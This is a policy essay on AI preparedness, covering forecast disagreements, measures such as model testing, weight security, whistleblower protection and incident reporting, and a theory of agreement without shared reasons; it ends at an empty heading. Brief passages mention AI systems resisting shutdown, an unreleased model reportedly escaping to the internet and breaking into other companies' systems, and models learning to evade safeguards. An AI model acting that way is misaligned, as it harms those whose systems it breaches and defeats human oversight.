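# Preparedness as common ground in the debate over AI risk

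## What is the preparedness agenda, and which disagreement is it meant to bridge?

Governments have to decide what to do about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) while the people who study it most closely disagree about how dangerous it is and how soon the danger might come. Some think a catastrophe could happen within a few years. Others expect AI to spread through the economy roughly as earlier technologies did, and think governments can deal with the harms as they appear. A government that acts on the wrong view would either impose burdensome laws it didn't need or risk disaster by regulating too little.

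Supporters of the preparedness agenda want governments to spend money now on expertise, information, testing and emergency plans for advanced AI, and to decide later whether to restrict how companies build or release it. They hope that people with opposed expectations about AI can agree on that much.

### How far apart informed people can be

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, had 22 people who disagreed about AI argue for eight weeks. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues divided them into eleven "concerned" and eleven "skeptics", and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned were all experts in relevant fields. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, and members of the wider effective altruism movement had suggested them. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters,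 people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and the other two were domain experts.

Each participant estimated the chance that AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. The term meant either human extinction or a collapse without recovery, in which fewer than a million people remain alive, or the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. By the end, the median estimate had fallen from 25% to 20% among concerned participants and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among skeptics, so the two groups were still more than a hundredfold apart. Debate contributed little even to this small change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed this to the attention that AI risk had begun to receive from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4.

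The disagreement persisted despite considerable effort. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31, and each group could summarise the other's case well. They also searched for cruxes, which are questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their estimates. One of the best was whether the testing group now called METR would find AI systems with certain autonomous abilities, such as resisting attempts to shut them down. On average, learning the answer would shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Most of their disagreement concerned the longer term or came from different habits of reasoning. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The concerned participants started from the extinction of large mammals on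 most continents after humans, the more intelligent species, arrived.

FRI chose these people because they disagreed, so the numbers show how far apart well-informed people can be but are weak evidence of where most experts stand. The gap also depended heavily on the question. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about the next thousand years, and counted a huge fall in population or human well-being as well as extinction, the median estimate was 30% among the skeptics and 40% among the concerned. Some skeptics found their own low estimates for 2100 alarming. One wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25% chance.

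### The forecasts of 2026

AI systems have changed a great deal since that exercise, but forecasts of when very powerful AI will arrive have not converged.

The panel that the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed in April and May 2026 is at the slow end of the forecasts. In FRI's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year was 2047. To meet the survey's demanding definition of AGI, a commercial system had to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

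The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for a scenario called *AI 2027*, is at the fast end. Its summer report, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), moved its expected dates only slightly earlier, but in November the group moved them much earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the group's new position that an AI that can take over AI research will probably arrive in 2027 unless someone deliberately slows the work, and that there is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, had previously put the first milestone at around 2030. Mowshowitz gave that milestone somewhat less than even odds of arriving in 2027.

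The second milestone is close to FRI's definition of AGI, so the forecasts can be roughly compared. Multiplying the two medians from FRI's experts gives about a 20% chance by 2039. The AI Futures forecasters put the chance two or three times as high by the end of 2027.

The November shift came mostly from one document. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that progress at the AI company Anthropic was running at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR credited most of the acceleration to AI's help with research, according to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Outsiders cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even among those most worried about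 AI, the usual view is still that the extreme dangers are a few years away rather than a few months.

The evidence is mixed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam used OpenAI's figures on its own internal work and found that the length of real tasks AI could complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the fast forecasts implied. He had little comparable data from Anthropic, the only company METR's report covers, so his finding does not directly contradict METR's. Todd (2026), however, scored eighteen months of predictions in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and concluded that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most and experts somewhat less, while company leaders had been a little too optimistic. FRI's survey provides a small example of such underestimation.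 Its panelists expected the best AI system at the end of 2026 to manage software tasks of three to four hours with 80% reliability, but METR credited an Anthropic model with just over three hours before the survey had closed.

Superforecasters made up most of FRI's skeptics in 2023, so Todd's result gives the concerned side a little support. But the cruxes that the 2023 participants examined explained very little of their disagreement about catastrophe, and a skeptic can accept that AI is improving faster than expected while still doubting that it will kill everyone.

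The forecasts are also unstable. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) shows that AI Futures researchers moved their dates later during 2025, and that two of them then moved theirs earlier in 2026, before the large jump in November. A government that set its legislative timetable by this group's forecasts would have rewritten it three times in two years.

### Too early and too late

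Agreement on a date would still leave what scholars of regulation call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than legislatures and agencies can adapt. Technical standards are one example. According to the ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), the international risk management standard for AI took four to five years to develop, which Chris Meserole, who directs the industry's Frontier Model Forum, called far too long. At that speed, a standard begun in November 2026 would appear around 2031, years after the fast forecasts and well before the slow ones.

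A related difficulty is the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Rules made early in the life of a technology are poorly informed, because nobody can yet predict its social consequences. By the time the consequences are plain, the technology has become part of the economy and is hard to control. In his words, "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." Demos Helsinki's *What is the Collingridge dilemma* adds that some knowledge of the likely effects may exist in the early phase, but only among the people building the technology, which matters for AI. Shen (2026) argues that AI makes the dilemma worse because it develops quickly, spreads across many sectors and is opaque.

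People draw opposite lessons from the Collingridge dilemma. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, want governance designed specifically for AI. Thierer (2018), in *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, complains that scholars who invoke the dilemma usually have early control in mind but seldom explain what it would involve. He expects societies to adapt and "muddle through", as they have before. The dilemma does not settle this disagreement, because it describes a drawback of acting early and a drawback of acting late without comparing them.

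### The agenda and its two rivals

The preparedness agenda is meant to reduce both downsides. Winter and Bullock (2026) set it out in full in *Radical Optionality* and define their position against two others.

The first rival approach is to leave AI to the market. On this view, which Winter and Bullock associate with Thierer, governments should enforce existing law, encourage voluntary standards and otherwise let companies build without asking permission. Winter and Bullock accept much of the reasoning, including the complaint that overregulation of nuclear power deprived the world of a great deal of clean energy. But they reply that nobody would leave the private ownership of nuclear weapons to the market, and that the state would eventually intervene if an AI system had comparable military uses. An unprepared government might then regulate harshly and badly.

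The second rival approach is to adopt binding rules on conduct now. These are legal duties that limit how AI may be developed or released, such as a licence that a company must obtain before training a powerful model. Winter and Bullock object that governments are poor at predicting technology and that rules, once made, are hard to undo. They cite a 1992 American law on home audio recording, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it.

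Supporters of the preparedness agenda propose a middle course in which governments avoid overregulation for now and spend very heavily on their own ability to regulate well later. They want governments to start at once because recruiting scarce experts, setting up secure testing and drafting flexible legal powers all take years. A government that waits until the danger is obvious will probably be too late to respond in proportion. The agenda includes some legal duties for companies, mainly to publish information (a transparency requirement) or give it to a public body (a reporting requirement). Supporters regard these duties as light because companies remain free to build and release what they like.

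Winter and Bullock state the four assumptions their case depends on. They assume that there is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years, that its capabilities and risks are deeply uncertain, that some government oversight is inevitable if it comes, and that building the institutions will take years. By transformative AI they mean AI that brings a change comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. A person can accept the first assumption without believing in a 2027 takeoff. FRI's 2026 panel, which gave late dates for AGI, also rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-level scale, on which agriculture is an example of level nine. On average, the experts gave a 35% chance to the top two levels and the superforecasters gave about 32%, though over a window a few years longer than Winter and Bullock's.

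Preparation helps more with the first half of Collingridge's dilemma, the difficulty of knowing a technology's effects early on, than with the second, the difficulty of changing the technology once people depend on it. Better information and trained staff reduce early ignorance and speed up later action, but they do not stop businesses, armies and ordinary users from coming to depend on AI in the meantime.

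### Risk skeptics and regulation skeptics

To serve as common ground, the agenda has to be acceptable to three camps. The *concerned* think advanced AI may cause a catastrophe within years or decades. *Risk skeptics* think such a catastrophe is very unlikely or far off. *Regulation skeptics* expect government rules on AI to do more harm than good for now, whatever they think of the risk.

Writers often treat the last two as one. *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay by the founder of a discussion project called AI Soup, traces most policy quarrels to different expectations about facts and suggests that opponents of regulation generally think AI "won't be that big a deal". It cites two forecasts from 2023. The economist Tyler Cowen guessed that AI would add a quarter to half a percentage point to annual growth in the United States. Two months later, the AI researcher Paul Christiano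 gave a 15% chance that by 2030 there would be an AI capable of building a structure around the sun to capture its entire energy output. People with such different expectations are unlikely to want the same laws. Winter and Bullock similarly write that the case for leaving AI to the market typically depends, at least tacitly, on doubts about how capable AI will become.

The link is looser than that. Demis Hassabis, who founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. In the same profile, he argued against writing rules before people understand the technology better, because "wrong regulation is worse than no regulation" (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026). The opposite combination also exists. The FRI participant who saw no policy difference between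 a 1% and a 25% chance of mass death was classed as a skeptic in that study.

Risk skeptics think the danger is improbable and object to spending public money and attention on it. Strong evidence of danger could persuade them to support even strict rules. Regulation skeptics distrust officials and the rules they would write, and alarming evidence may worry them more, since they expect frightened legislatures to write bad laws. Some critics hold both views. When California's legislature considered the AI safety bill SB 1047 in 2024, the policy writer Dean Ball opposed it as a precedent for regulating new technologies on "almost entirely speculative risks", and said he had never heard a persuasive argument that waiting for evidence would mean acting too late. The blogger Scott Alexander compared this to refusing nuclear safety rules because no plant had yet melted down.

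Supporters of the agenda tell risk skeptics that little will be lost if nothing happens. They tell regulation skeptics that preparing will delay the rules they fear. But regulation skeptics suspect that preparedness is a covert route to regulation, because a government that builds the capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Some people worried about AI risk believe that a government that waits for better information will act too late to prevent a catastrophe.

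## What would governments build or collect?

Whether these suspicions are justified depends partly on what the agenda contains. Two think tanks have published longer lists of measures that overlap with the one in Winter and Bullock's essay. *AI Preparedness*, from the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), offers twenty options for Europe. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, written by Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) for the US-based Institute for Progress, makes 23 recommendations. They wrote it after more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to develop ways to "pace" AI research done by AI systems themselves. They call their recommendations "low-regret", meaning that the government would lose little by adopting them even if the danger proved small.

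### How the authors chose

Winter and Bullock started from their four assumptions and, without scoring the measures, recommended whatever would improve a government's information or capacity while costing companies almost nothing. They did not treat public spending as a constraint, since they think a 5% chance of helping would justify the expense many times over. They left out wider emergency powers over AI companies because a government could abuse them, even though such powers would increase its options. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic, in which officials seemed to them to be using emergency powers to punish the company for its position in a contract negotiation.

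The Institute for Progress set five criteria. A measure should

- target only AI development that could cause serious and irreversible harm;
- slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible;
- cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks never appear;
- avoid putting cautious companies and countries at a disadvantage;
- avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse.

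The third criterion is stricter than anything Winter and Bullock ask for, because they accept that most of their measures would be redundant if AI progress stalled.

CFG used the most formal method for choosing measures. It began with more than forty candidates and five scenarios. In the scenarios, progress levels off, a few firms dominate, the United States and China race each other, governments cooperate after an incident or credible evidence of catastrophic risk, or AI systems take over their own development. Evaluators rated each measure for urgency, political tractability, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, stated their confidence in it, and voted for their ten favourites. CFG kept the twenty that did well in every scenario, and marked a measure as potentially controversial if at least three evaluators saw a serious downside in some scenario.

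CFG explains how it scored its options, but the scores are still opinions about scenarios that CFG wrote itself. CFG also warns that the options work as a system and that governments should not pick only a few. If that is right, each option is riskier than its own score suggests, because its value depends on the others. The first option, a unified European capital market, is among the hardest to achieve. CFG rates it very urgent, very difficult and low in political tractability.

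### Staff, testing and security

Expert staff rank high on all three lists. Winter and Bullock consider recruitment the most important part of building capacity, and CFG rates it very urgent because every other option needs people who understand the technology. Recruitment is difficult because private salaries can exceed public ones by orders of magnitude and government hiring is slow. CFG recommends paying close to industry rates. Winter and Bullock want agencies to hire more experts than they currently need so that they can act quickly in a crisis. They also suggest adding a reserve corps of private-sector experts for the US government to consult in an emergency. A reserve corps would be cheaper than permanent staff, but many of its members would probably work for the companies whose models had caused the emergency. Taxpayers would bear nearly all the cost of hiring permanent staff, but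 officials could then check companies' claims about their models themselves.

Much of these experts' work would be testing. In pre-release testing, evaluators check a model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, before a company releases it widely. Winter and Bullock want governments to run such tests and to subsidise independent testers such as METR. In the United States, they would begin with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models, by establishing it in law and increasing its funding. The Institute for Progress would also post CAISI staff inside the leading AI companies, where they could follow major research projects and see how the companies use unreleased models. CAISI would pass its findings to the agencies that handle disease, cyberattacks and financial risk.

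Taxpayers would pay the testers, and companies would contribute access and staff time. A government with a good testing programme could learn about a dangerous ability before the public had access to it. But while testing remains voluntary, officials learn only about the models that companies choose to submit.

Early warning is much less useful if someone has already stolen the model. A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run it. Winter and Bullock want the US government to write detailed but voluntary security standards, and to encourage compliance by making it a condition of grants and contracts. They also want officials to pass intelligence about foreign spying to the companies. The Institute for Progress recommends guidelines strong enough to resist attacks by states, and a secure government data centre for testing them. It cites estimates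 by RAND, a research organisation, that a small trial facility would cost $37–50 million and a larger one $277–345 million. Companies could move a sensitive model there, and testers could examine it with less risk of its escaping. CFG also proposes a high-security data centre, but mainly to make Europe less dependent on foreign infrastructure.

Meeting such standards would cost companies money, but only those that wanted public funding would be under pressure to meet them. If the weights were secure, a company could still withhold a dangerous model, and a government could still decide how people within its borders may use it.

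### Sharing, planning and updating

In an emergency, several agencies would need the same secret information at once. Winter and Bullock think it would be impossible to set up secure channels at short notice. They also think a better-informed government could respond with less restrictive measures. The Institute for Progress proposes assigning roles in advance. The Commerce Department would lead on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), the National Security Agency would advise on company security, and the Treasury would advise on risks to finance.

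The same applies to allies. CAISI and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), have tested models together before release, and CFG wants the European Union to form a wider partnership with the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan, South Korea and India. These arrangements mostly require officials' time.

Companies may also hesitate to warn each other about threats, because competition law restricts cooperation between rivals. Both American lists would loosen this constraint by exempting specified kinds of security or safety information. The Institute for Progress objects that a bill now before Congress would give companies only a defence to raise after being sued, when they might already have been through much expensive litigation.

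None of the lists contains a full emergency plan. The closest is the Institute for Progress's recommendation that CAISI write guidelines for the "day after" a sudden jump in AI capabilities, with advice from AI companies, chipmakers and independent testers. The guidelines would define unacceptable risk and how much human supervision automated research needs. They would also explain how companies could move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety research or commercial products without going out of business. Some of the guidelines would be if-then commitments, which take effect only when a stated condition is met. The Institute for Progress does not ask anyone to adopt the guidelines yet, and thinks the main benefit would come from the planning itself. The exercise would therefore require little and be easy to agree to, but it would give officials no new power to carry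 out the plan.

Governments could also prepare by writing legal definitions that can be updated. Any law on frontier models has to state which models it covers, and a fixed threshold can go out of date quickly. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a system whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research, but a $100 million threshold could still have missed an important model.

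Winter and Bullock would let an agency write the definition, since it can revise a rule much faster than a legislature can pass a law. This costs almost no money, but legislators give up some control, and small companies lose the certainty of a fixed threshold. Earlier versions of SB 1047 had a more flexible definition, and Winter and Bullock think the fixed threshold was probably there to reassure startups that the law would never apply to them. They would limit the agency's discretion and have elected officials supervise it. A definition has no effect until a law attaches duties to it, so this measure prepares for regulation more directly than the others do.

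### Defences and verification

Some defences help whether or not an attacker uses AI. The Institute for Progress recommends investing in them because withholding a dangerous American model only delays the threat. Chinese and openly released models have lagged the best American models by about eight months. For cybersecurity, the institute proposes a three-year national effort that would use AI to help find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. A second project would automatically translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents whole classes of security flaws.

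It recommends spending $80 million a year on genetic sequencing of samples from travellers, wastewater and clinics, so that health officials can spot unknown pathogens early. It also recommends stockpiling respirators and funding trials of technologies that clean indoor air. Researchers still dispute how much AI helps novices make biological weapons, but these measures would be useful in a natural epidemic too.

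CFG also wants AI-assisted cyber defence for critical infrastructure and rates it very urgent. Winter and Bullock's list has nothing comparable. Taxpayers would fund most of the work, although the Institute for Progress would also require DNA synthesis companies to screen their customers. Unlike most other measures on the lists, stronger defences could make some later regulation unnecessary, because society could cope with more capable models before needing to restrict them.

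The Institute for Progress devotes six more recommendations to checking what other countries do with their AI chips. One technique uses a data centre's power consumption to infer what kind of work it is doing. Another repeats a small sample of its computations to see whether they match what the owner declared. The institute estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on such methods, and it wants government, industry and philanthropists to share the cost of developing them. Without these methods, two governments that agreed to limit dangerous AI research would need intrusive inspections, or might have to shut down data centres, to be sure that the other side was complying. CFG suggests that Europe could be a neutral provider of similar technology.

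### Dangers that break no law

Employees of AI companies may know about dangers that outside testers have no reason to look for, but they can lose a great deal by speaking up. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at OpenAI, risked nearly $2 million in company equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for a "right to warn" the public. Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them, because those laws cover reports of illegal conduct and the risks they feared were not yet illegal.

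The gap is wide in AI because few rules apply to it. Winter and Bullock's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that found thousands of previously unknown software flaws. If a company had released a similar model without warning, it might have caused serious harm but would probably have broken no law. California's SB 53 protects some employees who disclose catastrophic risks, but only those whose job is to assess, manage or address them. European Union law protects people who report breaches of EU law, including breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, but generally not those who report a danger that involves no breach. Other industries have broader rules. US federal law, for instance, protects railway workers who report any hazardous safety condition.

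The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bill from three Republican and three Democratic senators, would close much of the gap. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report an AI-related breach of federal law or "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It would also protect those who report security lapses that could let someone steal an advanced AI system. They could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or someone inside the company with authority to act.

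An employer that retaliated would have to reinstate the worker and pay compensation, including double back pay with interest. The worker would complain to the Secretary of Labor first, and could usually sue if the Secretary did not decide within 180 days. No contract could waive these rights, even one that sent disputes to private arbitration.

Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support the bill but want Congress to delete the words "failure to appropriately respond", which have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. They argue that a worker would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company had responded badly, while the company could defend itself by pointing to any response, however cosmetic. The burden may be lighter than they suggest, because the bill also protects people who reasonably but mistakenly believe a violation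 has occurred. Even so, the bill might not protect someone who reports a danger before the company has had time to respond, when a warning would be most useful.

Gitau and colleagues identify other gaps in the bill. It leaves out many outside evaluators, who work for testing organisations rather than the AI company. It does not cover breaches of state law, although states have moved faster than Congress to regulate AI. It also does not protect public statements, so it would not have covered the 2024 open letter, and it does not mention company equity, which Kokotajlo stood to lose.

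For companies, the main downsides would be some unfounded lawsuits from former employees and, if the protections were too broad, a greater risk of losing trade secrets. Winter and Bullock recommend the bill, as does the Institute for Progress. Its lead sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in September, but Congress had not passed it by early November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

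### Disclosure and audits

Whistleblower protection restricts how companies treat employees. Disclosure laws would also require companies to produce information. Under a transparency requirement, a company publishes information that researchers and campaigners can examine, but this is unsuitable for trade secrets. Reporting to a government agency can cover more sensitive material, provided that the agency can keep it safe. Winter and Bullock want both kinds of requirement. They also want Congress to leave state transparency laws in force until it has written a federal replacement.

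They estimate that a reporting rule, which the Biden administration proposed and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. Preparing the contents, which included safety test results, would have taken more work, but the companies would already have run those tests for their own purposes.

The Institute for Progress would like companies to publish much more than this, including how much of their research AI systems perform and how they divide their computing power among tasks. It would leave all of that voluntary and use the law only to obtain information about risk management, serious incidents and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. Existing state laws are weak on incidents that happen inside a company. Neither SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that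 an unreleased model had reached the open internet and broken into other companies' systems. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require companies to report such an incident to the government within 72 hours.

Audits are the most demanding duty that Winter and Bullock would place on AI companies. An outside auditor would judge whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company was following it. Winter and Bullock admit that audits are a heavier burden than disclosure and would introduce them only once disclosure rules were working well. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the FRONTIER Act would require both disclosure and review by independent verification organisations from the start. The Institute for Progress supports the bill's disclosure and incident-reporting rules but takes no position on its wider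 regulatory provisions.

The table arranges the main measures by how far they bind companies.

| How far it binds companies | Measure | Who mainly pays | Winter and Bullock | Institute for Progress | CFG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | Expert hiring | Taxpayers | Yes, with a reserve corps | Yes | Yes |
| Not at all | Sharing between agencies and allies | Taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Partnerships with allies |
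| Not at all | Emergency planning | Taxpayers | Coordination between agencies | "Day after" guidelines | No |
| Hardly at all | Defences against any attacker | Taxpayers; DNA makers for screening | No | Cyber and biological | Cyber |
| Only through other laws | Updatable definitions | Almost no direct cost | Yes | No | No |
| By voluntary cooperation | Model testing | Taxpayers; companies give access | Yes | Yes | Safety research |
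| By voluntary standards | Security of model weights | Taxpayers and companies | Yes, with conditions on public contracts | Yes, with a secure data centre | Secure data centre |
| By a ban on retaliation | Whistleblower protection | Companies | Yes | Yes | No |
| By a duty to disclose | Transparency and reporting | Companies | Yes | Risk management, incidents and model behaviour | Existing EU code as a global baseline |
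| By outside checks | Audits | Companies | Yes, after disclosure | No | No |
| By a ban on some sales | Export controls on chips and equipment | Chip and equipment makers | No | Yes | No |

CFG's list looks very different from the others at first because half of its options, such as tax reform and the unified capital market, are broader than AI. The Institute for Progress also includes some general economic policy, on power lines and data centre construction. Otherwise, the lists have much in common where companies have few obligations, although only Winter and Bullock include updatable definitions and only they omit the defences.

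They differ more over legal duties. Winter and Bullock would go as far as requiring audits, while the Institute for Progress would require only disclosure. CFG proposes no new duties for AI developers, but it writes for governments that already have the AI Act. It would simplify EU digital rules and promote the Act's code of practice for general-purpose AI outside the EU. None of the three would make companies get a licence before training or releasing a model.

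The strictest rules on any of the lists would apply to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment. The Institute for Progress wants the United States to tighten its limits on sales to China, so that American AI companies have a longer lead and can take more care. It counts these controls as low-regret, but chipmakers would lose sales whether or not AI turned out to be dangerous.

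## Why might people who expect different futures support the same measures?

A government needs a reason to pay for the measures on these lists, even those that would cost companies little. Winter and Bullock try to give one that does not depend on a particular forecast. They assume that transformative AI may arrive within ten years, that its effects are deeply uncertain, that some government oversight is inevitable, and that competent institutions take years to build. They conclude that governments should start building these institutions now and avoid overregulating in the meantime.

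### Who can reject the assumptions

Risk skeptics are the most likely to reject the assumption that transformative AI is possible, but they can accept it, because a person can expect AI to change the world enormously without expecting a catastrophe. Winter and Bullock do not defend the assumption, because they consider that beyond the scope of their essay. In a shorter version for a general audience, Bullock (2026) asks readers to grant only that such AI might arrive within about fifteen years, and does not try to persuade those who are certain that the predictions are hype.

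People who are confident in either direction can reject the assumption of deep uncertainty. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks disaster is more likely than not unless the AI race slows while models are around the human level. On that view, governments already know enough to act. A regulation skeptic who is sure AI rules will do harm has little reason to support building the ability to write them.

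There is good evidence of uncertainty about technical rules, at least. In *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions*, Caleb Watney recalls that two or three years ago AI safety researchers mostly favoured including their own research in the text used to train models, so that the models would understand what people wanted from them. The emerging view is the opposite, because that research can teach a model to evade the safeguards it describes. A law based on the earlier advice might have made models more dangerous. But this example does little to answer Wiblin, who wants companies to have more time for testing and does not ask Congress to choose a training method.

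Dean Ball, one of the best-known critics of AI licensing, largely accepts that government oversight is inevitable. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he argues that no single licensing body could handle AI's wide range of risks, and that licensing would concentrate too much power. But he also concludes from the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview that a laissez-faire approach is unlikely to work. He has proposed letting companies opt in to supervision by competing private regulators. Winter and Bullock point out that a competent public office would still have to license those regulators and revoke the licences of bad ones.

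The claim that institutions take years to build has some counterexamples. Within a year of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik, the United States created NASA, the defence research agency DARPA and a national education programme. Watney cites these cases and thinks a shock could change AI policy just as quickly, and that legislators will then turn to whatever proposals are available. If so, a government might be able to set up an agency quickly, but it needs to work out beforehand what the agency should do and who could run it. People who expect extreme danger by 2027 can agree that institutions take years to build and conclude that preparation will therefore finish too late.

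### What a 5% chance would justify

Winter and Bullock also make the much stronger claim that governments should spend an "almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital" on preparation. They argue that even a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the most important invention in history would justify this a thousand times over.

The argument is reasonable for cheap measures. Watney estimates that a CAISI able to carry out the Trump administration's AI Action Plan would cost about $84 million a year. If a year's funding had a 5% chance of helping, it would pay for itself as long as the help was worth at least $1.7 billion, which is easy to reach if the agency might prevent a major cyberattack. For the funding to pay for itself a thousand times over, the help would have to be worth $1.7 trillion. That is possible if AI matters as much as the Industrial Revolution, but "some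 positive impact" could also mean something as small as a slightly better report to Congress. Winter and Bullock give the probability of a benefit but not its size, and the case for an almost unlimited budget depends on both.

They also leave out what else a government could do with the money. The Institute for Progress's proposal to sequence pathogens would cost $80 million a year, nearly the same as CAISI, and it too has at least a 5% chance of doing some good. So do many projects that have nothing to do with AI. A government that can't afford them all has to decide which would help most, and the 5% argument gives it no way to compare them.

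Political capital is even scarcer. Winter and Bullock themselves note, in discussing preemption, that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. A legislator who spends months on one AI bill has less time for another. Watney blames the failure to fund CAISI properly mainly on inertia, competing priorities and low political salience, and a larger budget would not fix any of these.

The possibility of harm is a more serious problem, because high stakes magnify harms as well as benefits. If a measure has a 5% chance of helping and a 5% chance of doing equal damage, its expected benefit is zero however important AI turns out to be. Winter and Bullock warn against counterproductive measures and limit their claim to those that seem likely to do more good than harm. But judging which measures meet that condition is the difficult part, and the expected-benefit calculation is useful only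 after someone has done so.

They use much the same reasoning against people who say that even a tiny chance of extinction justifies strict rules. They reply that restricting AI in democracies might not make extinction less likely, since authoritarian states would continue the research, and that a richer society with better AI might prevent other catastrophes. Their own measures need the same check. A testing team would probably pass it easily, but some forms of mandatory reporting might not, since Winter and Bullock admit that badly designed requirements could hold back innovation.

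### Agreement without a shared reason

People can also support a measure without accepting Winter and Bullock's argument for it. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described what he called incompletely theorized agreements. He was most interested in agreements on a particular outcome, and perhaps on a modest explanation for it, among people who disagree about the underlying principles. For example, some people might vote for a law protecting endangered species because they think humans have duties to nature, while others vote for it because they care about the stability of ecosystems or hope that an obscure plant will yield a medicine.

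Sunstein took another example from the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write guidelines for punishing federal crimes. They disagreed about which crimes deserved the harshest punishment, and they lacked evidence precise enough to set sentences by how well they deterred crime. So they gave up on a general theory and based the guidelines mainly on the average sentences judges had imposed in the past.

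Scholars of AI policy have since borrowed the idea, hoping to unite people who worry about present harms, such as biased algorithms, with people who worry about much more capable systems. It fits the preparedness agenda well because a risk skeptic can vote to fund model testing without conceding that AI might kill everyone, and a concerned person can vote the same way and keep campaigning for binding rules. Sunstein counted this among the main advantages of such agreements in law, because the losers in a particular case "lose a decision, but not the world".

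Winter and Bullock already have something like this agreement with the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, which expects AI to change the economy slowly. Its article *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* argues that slow economic change offers little protection against misuse, because an attacker can use a new tool without waiting for businesses to adopt it. Withholding a dangerous model would help for only a few months, until others matched it. The article therefore calls on governments to invest heavily in resilience now, and warns that those that don't will end up imposing restrictions that are more burdensome and less effective.

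AI as Normal Technology makes an argument close to Winter and Bullock's warning that unprepared governments regulate badly, but the two would not fund exactly the same measures. It calls for resilience, which mostly means defences, and these are missing from Winter and Bullock's list. The clearest overlap is on pre-release testing. AI as Normal Technology describes voluntary testing as a fairly mild intervention that could give defenders more time if governments did it well.

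Sunstein distinguished agreement on particular outcomes from agreement on a general principle whose meaning is left open. Legislators have often been able to create a regulatory agency only by agreeing that its rules should be "feasible" or "reasonable" and leaving others to decide what that requires. "Governments should be prepared for AI" is a general principle, while "Congress should give CAISI $84 million a year" is a particular measure. Winter and Bullock's updatable definitions are closer to a general principle, since an agency would fill them in later. A skeptic could reasonably support the funding and oppose the definitions.

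Agreement also doesn't prove that a measure is good. As Sunstein acknowledged, the Sentencing Commission may have built the ignorance or prejudice of earlier judges into its guidelines. Two camps might likewise agree to fund an agency that turns out to be useless.

### A worked example

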